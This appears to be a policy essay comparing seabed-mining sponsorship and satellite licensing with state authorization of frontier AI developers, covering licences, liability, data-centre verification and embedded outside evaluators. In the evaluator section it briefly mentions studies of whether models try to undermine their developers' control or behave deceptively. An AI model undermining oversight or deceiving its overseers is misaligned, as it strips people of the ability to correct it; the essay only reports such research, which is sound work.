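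Greenpeace International (2026) accuses TMC of using subsidiaries to gain access to areas reserved for developing countries. The history supports at least part of this, because Canadian sponsorship alone could not have given NORI and TOML access to the reserved sites they applied for in 2008. The need for access is enough to explain why they chose Nauru and Tonga as sponsors, though light regulation may also have attracted them, since neither country had a seabed mining law at the time.

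Cost may also affect which state a company chooses. The Authority's 2024 briefing paper mentions that some sponsoring states have given private contractors tax exemptions. A company with an exemption pays less than a competitor whose sponsor grants none, even if both follow the same environmental rules.

Impossible Metals, an American start-up, has applied for an exploration contract through a Bahraini company. It needed a foreign sponsor because the United States cannot sponsor companies for contracts with the Authority. In July 2026 the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition suggested rejecting the application, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Bahrain's absence from the Authority's list of national laws is a reason for concern about its supervision, but it does not show that Impossible Metals was looking for a lenient sponsor.

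Small states reply that sponsorship is their lawful way to take part in seabed mining, and that UNCLOS was meant to let them do so. Nauru could not finance an exploration programme alone, so it needs a foreign investor, and an investor that pays for everything will usually want control. A strict ownership test could leave the reserved sites to large developing countries with their own mining companies, such as China and India. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the intersessional working group on Effective Control* (2025) records that some delegations feared new barriers for developing states.

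This is a good argument for allowing foreign investment, but it does not show that the sponsor alone can supervise the investor. The secretariat admitted in 2014 that a sponsor may be unable to control a foreign parent on which its contractor depends, and so fail in its own duties. Requiring the parent's home state to co-sponsor would help on ordinary sites. On reserved sites, governments would have to decide how much control a developing country must keep for its participation to be more than a formality.

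### The 2026 draft test

The latest proposal, the Netherlands and Canada's *Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026), is meant to avoid a choice between the two readings. It would require the Legal and Technical Commission to ask who can in fact direct how a company mines and complies with the rules. The Commission would examine shares, voting rights, loans that lenders can convert into shares, and the power to appoint most of the directors. It could find only one effective controller for a company at a time.

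Suppose investors from state D appoint Corrin's board, but state C's law lets its officials overrule the board on mining operations, and state C has a working agency that can do so. State C would then be the effective controller, and state D would not have to sponsor Corrin. If state C could only enforce Corrin's contract, or had no agency able to overrule the board, state D's investors would have effective control. Under this test, a small state benefits from building a capable regulator, which seems fairer than judging it by the size of its investment.

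The draft has some gaps. It does not count economic dependence as control unless it comes with specific rights to direct the mining, so a parent could have great influence by threatening to stop paying and still not count as in control. The draft also leaves open how far beyond the immediate owner to look for a parent company. Following the wording of the treaty, it recognizes only parties to UNCLOS and their nationals as controllers. So if an American parent really runs the Bahraini company, the test does not identify another state that must sponsor it.

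Delegates supported the factual approach in July 2026 but had not agreed on the text. Some wanted the Commission to review control throughout a contract's term, and some said it would need members who know corporate law. Both suggestions make sense because investors can rearrange a company's ownership much faster than the Authority can approve a contract.

### Satellite claims through Tonga and Rwanda

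A satellite operator needs a government to file its claim to radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Around 1990 Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, far more than it could use for its own communications. After objections from Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite organization, Tonga kept a handful and rented positions to foreign operators. These operators chose Tonga more for access to scarce positions than for its regulation.

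In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit. The filings are linked to E-Space, a company founded by the American satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler. A company with such an ambitious plan may prefer a lenient government, but a filing only claims a place in the queue for frequencies. It does not license a launch or give an operator the right to serve customers in other countries. ITU rules adopted in 2019 also require operators of large constellations to launch their satellites in stages or lose part of their claim, whichever state filed it.

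There is little evidence since then that operators have moved their licences to states with weaker safety rules. When the FCC refused Swarm a licence, the company launched its satellites without one rather than getting one from a more lenient regulator. Companies can still shop around, because national laws have gaps and differ on matters such as insurance. The main deterrent is probably that satellite businesses need customers in large markets, where regulators can impose their own conditions.

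### Which remedies work?

The 2011 opinion imposes the same duties on rich and poor sponsoring states. Equal duties are necessary, but they do little to prevent unequal enforcement. Ships under black-listed flags have far higher detention rates than ships under white-listed ones, although much the same international safety rules bind both groups of flag states.

Control tests can bring in another government with more inspectors and more power over the parent company. They work less well if that government is also lenient or is outside the treaty, and companies can restructure to pass them. Proposals in the International Seabed Authority's *Template for submission of textual proposals during the 30th session* (2025) address some of these problems. If a contractor's ownership changed before the right sponsors were in place, its contract would normally end automatically, and mining would have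 to stop if the Authority was still reviewing the new sponsorship. Parent companies might also have to promise to pay for damage their subsidiaries cause, so the company with the money could be made to pay without a decision on which state has control.

Inspection by other states has the best evidence behind it, because inspectors find dangerous ships and stop them whatever the flag state has done. It would be harder to copy in space or on the deep seabed, because satellites don't come into port and an inspector on a dock cannot see what a collector did to the seabed 4,000 metres down. However, mining ships have to bring their minerals ashore, so port states could check their records and equipment. The Authority's own inspectors could check what port states cannot, if governments agree on the inspectors' powers.

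Market access conditions, such as the FCC's five-year disposal rule and the register in the proposed EU Space Act, are the closest equivalent for satellites. An operator would gain little in the US or EU market from having a lenient home regulator. The seabed equivalent is the ban on recognizing mineral rights acquired outside UNCLOS.

These conditions fail when a company can do without the market, just as port inspection fails when a ship can avoid the port. The conditions also let the governments of the largest markets set rules for everyone else, including rules that mainly protect their own industries. A small state could reasonably object, especially if it had no part in writing the rules.

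## What would state authorization of frontier AI developers consist of?

A frontier AI developer would need a government's permission before it trained a very powerful model, used it internally or released it. The government would then have to keep inspecting the company, and would answer to other states if it failed to. Several existing laws impose some of these requirements, but the closest scrutiny of American developers probably comes from outside evaluators whom the companies chose to let in.

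### Which activities would need a licence?

Licensing could start with training, when a developer builds a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips. A regulator needs a simple test for which training runs to cover, and the usual test is training compute, the total number of calculations used. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

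Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a rule based on a proxy can fail to serve its purpose. An article from the Institute for Law & AI calls this "governance misspecification" and takes one of its examples from the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so it did not break the rule. The superpowers did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979. A compute threshold would fail in a similar way if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute. The article recommends that laws state their purpose and that governments review them often. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold.

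A developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside the company sees it, and that use can include writing code and running experiments for the next model. A law that covered only training and release would miss this internal use, leaving the same kind of gap that American space law leaves for activities in orbit.

A developer should probably need one kind of permission to sell access to a model running on its own computers and another to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Publication should require a stricter test beforehand, because a regulator can order a developer to switch off a service but can't recover published weights, which anyone can copy and keep.

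### Conditions and supervision

Developers already publish policies on how they will test and secure their models. A regulator could attach such a policy to the licence, as the FCC approved DISH's plan for disposing of its satellite. A developer that skipped a promised test would then breach its licence, and the regulator would not have to prove that the model had harmed anyone.

Other conditions could cover the security of the weights, prompt reports of incidents, a tested way to shut the model down, and insurance. The developer should also need the state's consent before control of the company or the weights changes hands. No company could honestly guarantee that its model will never do harm, so most conditions would have to be obligations of conduct, like the FCC's requirement that satellites be "designed and operated" to come down within a set time.

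For continuing supervision, the state could place its own inspectors inside the company, with access to training records, internal test results and staff. They would need the power to pause a training run immediately. Under its contract with NORI, Nauru may have to wait for arbitrators before a disputed suspension takes effect, and an AI developer could finish a training run during a similar delay. A statute should also set the fee that pays for inspections so that, unlike Nauru's regulator, the inspectors do not have to justify their budget to the company they supervise.

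### A register and an international body

Entries in the UN register of space objects do not have to name a satellite's operator or the government that licensed it. An AI register could avoid this gap by listing each licensed model with its developer, the licensing state, the activities the licence covers, and any transfer or withdrawal. Details of each model's design could stay in a part that only regulators see.

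An international body could only keep this register, as UNOOSA does for satellites. At the other extreme, it could sign contracts with developers, as the International Seabed Authority does with miners. But AI models are not the common heritage of humankind, as the seabed's minerals are, so states would have to create the power to do this from scratch.

A middle course would be a body that sets minimum standards and checks whether national regulators apply them. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* helps to decide what those standards should cover by comparing nine policy areas. It finds strong benefits from international rules in areas that include model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and oversight of the companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and the distribution of chips.

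### Who would pay for damage?

Suppose Larch Systems, an invented developer, ignores a security condition in its licence. Criminals steal its model and use it to shut down hospitals in another country, causing $2 billion of damage. Larch can pay only $500 million of this.

If states copied the space rule for damage on the ground, the responsible state would owe the full $2 billion even if its regulator had done everything right. If they copied the seabed rule, Larch would be liable first, and the state would pay only if the state's own failure had caused the damage. If the regulator had been careful, the hospitals would lose $1.5 billion unless states had also created a compensation fund.

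Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, draws on the rules for nuclear power, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental harm, rather than on space or seabed law. The possible tools include strict liability, shared compensation funds and "channelling", which directs claims to one party so that victims need not work out whom to sue. Channelling would help with AI because there may be several companies between the developer and the victim. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

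Channelling claims to the developer would settle this, but a careless chatbot firm would escape liability unless the developer could recover money from it. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks, since the public benefit may be less clear than for vaccines. That is a good reason to use compulsory insurance and an industry fund before public money.

### One developer and four states

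Suppose Larch is incorporated in state A, trains its models in a data centre in state B, belongs to investors in state C and sells to customers in state D. (These are not the states in the earlier examples.) The three approaches below would give different states the job of controlling it.

| | State A: incorporation | State B: training | State C: owners | State D: customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
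| **A rule like Article VI** | Responsible, and the best candidate to authorize Larch | Also responsible for training on its territory | Probably not responsible | Not for training; possibly for the service offered there |
| **Sponsorship with effective control** | Must sponsor | No role | Must also sponsor if its investors have effective control | No role |
| **A market-access rule** | May have to meet state D's standards | May have to meet state D's standards | No role | Decides whether Larch may sell there, but does not answer for its training |

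In the first row, responsibility follows jurisdiction, which is probably the best reading of "national activities". State B resembles a state that hosts a launch site. It can stop the training run, but it loses most of its leverage once Larch has copied the finished weights to another country. State A can still give Larch orders after that, so it is better placed for continuing supervision.

Under sponsorship, which states must sponsor Larch depends on what "effective control" means. If incorporation is enough, only state A must. If ownership matters, state C must too, and either government can block the project by refusing. Under the draft test from the Netherlands and Canada, control would depend on whether state A's officials can in fact overrule Larch's board. None of these readings gives a role to state B, where the data centre is. That would be a serious omission for AI, because the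 data centre is the easiest part of the business to inspect.

State D can set conditions for its own market without a treaty. It could examine Larch's model itself, or accept the model only if a government it trusts had licensed the developer. In the second case, it would have to specify whether the license must come from state A, state B or both.

These approaches can also work together. State A could license Larch, with state C as co-sponsor, and state B could forbid data centres to start a large training run without proof of that licence. A similar check by launch providers would have kept Swarm's unlicensed satellites on the ground. State D could then exclude any model trained without the licence.

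### How much of this exists in late 2026?

The table compares what four sets of rules provide. The entries for the laws follow their texts as enacted.

| | Permission beforehand | Supervision afterwards | Power to stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act (2024)** | None for general-purpose models; the developer notifies the Commission when a model reaches the threshold | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
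| **California's 2025 act** | None; large developers publish a safety framework | Developers report serious incidents and summarize the risks of internal use | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| **China's 2023 measures on generative AI** | Security assessment and filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Internet regulators and other ministries inspect services | Regulators can suspend a service |
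| **White House accord (2026)** | None | Outside auditors or evaluators who work with the companies | None |

China's rules come closest to authorization, but they apply to services for the public, so a company that trains a model and uses it only internally does not need to file. The EU's supervision is stronger than its prior control. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly apply to models that companies place on the EU market, and foreign developers must appoint a representative there. This makes the Act largely a market-access rule, with the EU in the position of state D.

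California came closer to controlling training itself in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in a way to shut it down fully. The governor vetoed the bill that September (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The 2025 act relies mostly on disclosure. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later that year.

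The main federal arrangement is the accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it sets voluntary standards, including independent audits. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signatories consider it "morally binding" and it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". A licence could later make some of the accord's promises binding, but for now the companies hold no licence that could be withdrawn if they break them.

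### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The article says Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can demand redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

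Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank. METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily.

For a November report, METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, and interviewed its staff about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. But METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

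The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The concern about rivals is a good argument against publishing everything, but a licensing authority could have required Anthropic to show it the evidence in confidence.

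OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
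- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

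*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the conditions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots also have end dates, whereas continuing supervision should last as long as the developer keeps training and using powerful models.

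A government could supply some of what these arrangements lack. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A public regulator that collected a fee from every developer and chose the evaluators would make that independence easier to achieve.

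### What have researchers proposed?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for using states as intermediaries. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would have to regulate its developers to an agreed minimum standard. Other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

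Certification could depend on having these trade bans in national law. A government that left enforcement to others, as states often do, would then risk losing its own certificate. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, partly to protect trade secrets. The organization could monitor companies on behalf of states with few experts, which would have helped a sponsor like Nauru.

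Trager and colleagues modeled their proposed organization on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering, not on the Outer Space Treaty or UNCLOS. They wanted a global summit to start the process and states to agree on the structure within six months. More than three years later, states have not created the organization, and the American accord relies on companies' promises instead of state certification.

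Existing and proposed AI treaties have taken other approaches. In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding international treaty on AI risks. It works through states but lets each choose how to address the risks from private companies, and it does not require licences. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track AI chips to check compliance. The draft is closer to arms control than to authorization because its main purpose is to stop the largest training runs.

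Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk, even without a new treaty. They start from the precautionary principle, which they think now extends beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They then cite the 2011 seabed opinion's passage on precaution to argue that states must act on plausible signs of risk from AI. They also connect this duty to the right to life in human rights law.

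Extending the Chamber's reasoning on precaution from seabed mining to AI is the hardest step to defend. The Chamber was describing the duties of states that had chosen to sponsor a miner, and it found only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The International Court of Justice has since applied that reasoning more widely, but still only to environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment, and a World Trade Organization panel that found its legal status unsettled. The argument from the right to life is probably safer, because it does not depend entirely on precaution having become a general rule.

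Even if they are right, a duty to regulate does not require a government to issue licences. A stronger version of the precautionary principle would come close to requiring licences, because developers would have to prove that a product is safe before a state allowed it on the market. Druzin and colleagues accept that this version does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in the Pulp Mills case.

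## Where does the space and seabed model fit AI developers, and where does it fail?

State authorization suits large training runs quite well, because they need big data centres that a government can find, enter and switch off. It works poorly once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them. Its other serious weakness is that it relies on the developer's home state, which may have strong reasons to protect the company.

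### Where AI is easier to supervise

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and most of them are in the United States or China. If those two governments supervised their own developers well, they would cover most of the danger. Safe shipping, by contrast, depends on dozens of flag states. The UN satellite register is already fairly complete, largely because of similar concentration: one government files lists for one company, Starlink.

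With so few developers, a single refusal would leave an enormous gap. The number of developers may also grow. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that a dangerous model requires, which would put one within reach of more companies and countries. That is a reason to start licensing while there are still few developers.

A government also has stronger powers on its own territory than at sea or in orbit. The FCC could fine DISH for leaving EchoStar-7 too low, but it could not send anyone to move the satellite. Inspectors can enter a data centre, question the staff and have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this physical control as a dependable last resort. If every chip is in a monitored building, officials can stop a training run even when they cannot tell what the chips are doing.

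A state's authority over its territory is less useful when a company trains abroad. Larch Systems, the invented developer, is incorporated in state A but trains in state B, so state A's inspectors would need state B's permission to enter. State A could refuse to license training in any country that keeps state A's inspectors out.

The due diligence standard in the 2011 seabed opinion, which rises with risk and new knowledge, also suits AI. Supervision that was adequate for last year's model could be negligent for this year's, without any change to the treaty. But the companies hold much of the knowledge about risk, so a lazy regulator could plead ignorance. The Chamber's rule that a state must act on plausible signs of risk partly prevents this. An AI treaty could also require states to collect the evidence.

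Technical rules can also change without a new treaty, as they did when the FCC cut its disposal limit for satellites from 25 years to five. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that future AI regulation may similarly refer to outside standards, and notes that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC already have a joint subcommittee on AI.

The International Seabed Authority, by contrast, has not finished its mining rules, and Pecoraro and Shah call drafting them an arduous task. This is probably because the Authority needs consensus, while the FCC could act alone. An AI agreement would do better to set a minimum standard and leave thresholds and test methods to regulators or a small expert body.

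### What outsiders can observe

A company could start a training run without anyone outside noticing, which is impossible with a rocket launch. The data centre is much easier to detect than the training run. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of these chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its heat and transmission lines.

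Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how small a data centre can be and still be detected. They cite a test in which a detection program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
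| **100** | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think only about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and three companies make the memory they need.

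Finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the remaining work into checking that a developer's declared activities are what it says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
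- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but how well they work is uncertain. The technical methods will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve many open problems.

Most of this research is about states checking on rivals that may be hiding something. A home state's task is much easier, because it can send inspectors with legal powers into the building. It is harder for other states to know that it has done so. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The International Seabed Authority has not solved this problem either, since its list of 44 countries covers their laws but not their inspections. The new verification tools may therefore be most useful for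 checking on the supervising governments.

All of these methods are also limited in what they can detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a ban would ideally cover dangerous development itself, but people understand the dangers too poorly to define it. Its checks are therefore designed to detect large training runs as a proxy. The FAA has an easier job with rockets because it can calculate the maximum probable loss from a launch.

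### Faults that better execution could fix

Internal use of a model is harder to observe than training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage provide evidence about a released model, but not about one that stays inside the company. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. Similarly, the FCC discovered on its own that Swarm had launched without authorization, but it did not discover Swarm's ground tests on its own.

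Legislatures can fix much of this. Kwon and Casper found that a federal bill introduced in 2025 would let its regulator demand code and weights, but only from companies it already knew to investigate, and would allow enforcement only after a model's release. New York's law makes developers register, but the registration does not identify the models they use internally. Neither New York nor California provides for an independent check on what developers report about internal use.

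*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report what their models can do, how they use them, what safety measures they have, and who is in charge. Sensitive details could go into private reports to the regulator. A dishonest company could still leave things out, so the regulator would also need people on site, as American nuclear regulators have.

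Regulators may also know less than the companies they supervise. Some seabed contractors have withheld exploration data from the Authority, and Nauru would struggle to match TMC's expertise. But licensing makes it easier to get information, because the applicant has to persuade the regulator. A government can refuse any developer that withholds its test results, and it can charge fees high enough to hire people who understand the results. Even then, some uncertainty would remain, because developers themselves do not fully know what a new model can do. A regulator may therefore have to demand more tests or a slower release without being sure that either is necessary.

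### Faults in the model itself

A state may favour a developer it depends on. Nauru stands to lose large payments if it withdraws its sponsorship of NORI, and a country whose army and economy rely on an AI company would have far more to lose. Better officials would not remove this conflict of interest, because the model requires the state that benefits most from the company to supervise it.

Supporters can reply that an accident would also harm the home state, which might have to compensate foreign victims. That gives it some reason to be strict, but a government may discount an accident that seems unlikely and still want this year's tax revenue.

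Foreign investors can add to the pressure. *Sea of investment* (2026) warns that international investment law may limit a sponsoring state's power to regulate for environmental reasons, and uses Nauru and TMC as its example. If state A suspended Larch's licence, Larch's owners in state C might bring a claim under that law. An AI treaty could exclude such claims and let other states' inspectors join those of the home state. Joint inspection is probably more valuable, because a government finds it harder to overlook a problem that foreign inspectors have seen.

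Published weights are a more basic difficulty because people can copy them without limit and modify the model with much less computing power than its original training needed. A launch is as irreversible as publication, but a dead satellite remains a single object that radar can track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, the draft treaty limits training to 10²⁴ calculations, but further training of an existing model to only 10²³. It would also monitor groups of chips equivalent to just 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

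Authorization can still work before a developer publishes an AI model's weights, because a regulator can refuse permission. But a single lenient state could allow a dangerous model to be released to everyone. Ports can detain a badly maintained ship whatever flag it flies, but states have no equivalent way to stop a file that is already on thousands of computers. Continuing supervision, the other half of the space and seabed approach, can do almost nothing after publication.

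Harm may also spread before anyone can show who caused it. Canada knew whose reactor had fallen on its territory in 1978, but an AI system may pass through several companies and countries before it hurts someone. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one known chatbot, it was uncertain which country's courts would hear the case and which country's laws would apply.

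Under the seabed rules, claimants would also have to prove that the state's own failure caused the damage. Regulators could make developers keep records that help trace harm. Tran also notes recent European reforms that shift part of the burden of proof to companies. An AI treaty could similarly shift part of the burden to states by presuming that their failure caused the damage, which the Chamber refused to do in 2011. The problem therefore lies in the seabed liability rules, which states could change while keeping the licensing system.

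### Would strict state liability help?

In the earlier example of the stolen model, a careful state A owed nothing for the $1.5 billion of damage that Larch could not pay. Strict liability would make state A pay that amount, and the hospitals would not have to examine how well state A's regulator had done its job.

A due diligence rule always lets a state avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care, as *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out for Article VI. Strict liability would remove that defense, but victims would still have to trace the harm to Larch, and money cannot reverse every kind of damage.

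The number of parties to each space treaty gives little support to the common worry that strict liability would stop states from joining. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 2025) lists 100 parties to the Liability Convention at the start of 2025. The agreement on rescuing astronauts had the same number, and the Registration Convention, which mainly requires paperwork, had 76. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the Liability Convention. States do stay out of space treaties they dislike, since only 17 have joined the Moon Agreement.

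Most parties to the Liability Convention have never launched anything, so it protects them and puts almost no burden on them. The space powers accepted strict liability when governments carried out nearly all launches. *From the Sectoral Angle to the General Rules* (Gubrynowicz, 2023) calls the convention the first and last treaty to impose such liability on states as states.

From 1978 to 2006, the International Law Commission worked on general rules for harm caused by lawful activities. Its first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted to make strict state liability the general rule, but most governments resisted. Some argued that space was a special case. In the 1990s, as private investors moved into space, the Commission lost interest in the Liability Convention as a model and turned to treaties on nuclear accidents, which make the operator liable first and the state a guarantor.

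AI development has been largely private from the start, so the United States and China would probably refuse unlimited strict liability for their developers. A treaty without them would compensate very few victims. The nuclear approach seems more realistic, especially if the industry pays before taxpayers do.

There are already proposals for the industry's liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for, much as American insurers share the cost when another insurer fails.

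Under a combined system, Larch would pay the $500 million it could afford and the other developers would pay the remaining $1.5 billion. State A would guarantee any shortfall up to a fixed limit, and would owe more only if its own supervision had been careless. The other developers would have a reason to watch Larch and report problems, but they would also complain, fairly, about paying for a rival's mistakes. A very large disaster could bankrupt them all. The limit on state A's guarantee would leave some losses unpaid, but might persuade state A to join.

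### Two alternatives

States could instead let an international body license developers directly. This would prevent home states from favouring their own developers and hold every developer to the same standard. The International Seabed Authority is the closest example, and its experience is discouraging. It asked NORI three questions in March 2026 and was still waiting for answers when NORI took it to court. An AI licensing body would also need access to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and major powers would have to let it stop their leading companies.

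Few researchers propose going that far. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include licences for developers or users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with an international agency that would start by testing frontier models. The agency would not try out audits and inspections of data centres until its fifth phase. This role is more plausible for an international body because states would keep the power to license, while outsiders checked how they used it.

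The other alternative is to make access to chips or markets conditional on supervision. The same paper proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. So few companies make advanced chips that the states where those companies operate could refuse to supply any country that does not supervise its developers. Unlike a rule that applies only to released products, a condition on chips would also affect companies that use their models only internally. It could put pressure on states that had not joined any treaty, much as the FCC's five-year rule applies to foreign satellite operators who want American customers.

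A powerful state can stay outside any treaty, as the United States has stayed outside UNCLOS, and an international licensing body for AI would have the same problem. In Mathlouthi's view, customary duties on pollution would still bind such a state, but AI has no equally well-established custom.

Conditions on access are the best way to deal with most outsiders, but they work poorly against the strongest ones. A country that makes its own chips, or has already bought enough of them, can ignore a supplier's threat to cut it off. The United States is also an essential part of the chip supply chain and a huge market for AI. Other countries could still refuse to buy from unsupervised American developers, but they would give up some of the best models available, and those developers could keep training and using them at home.
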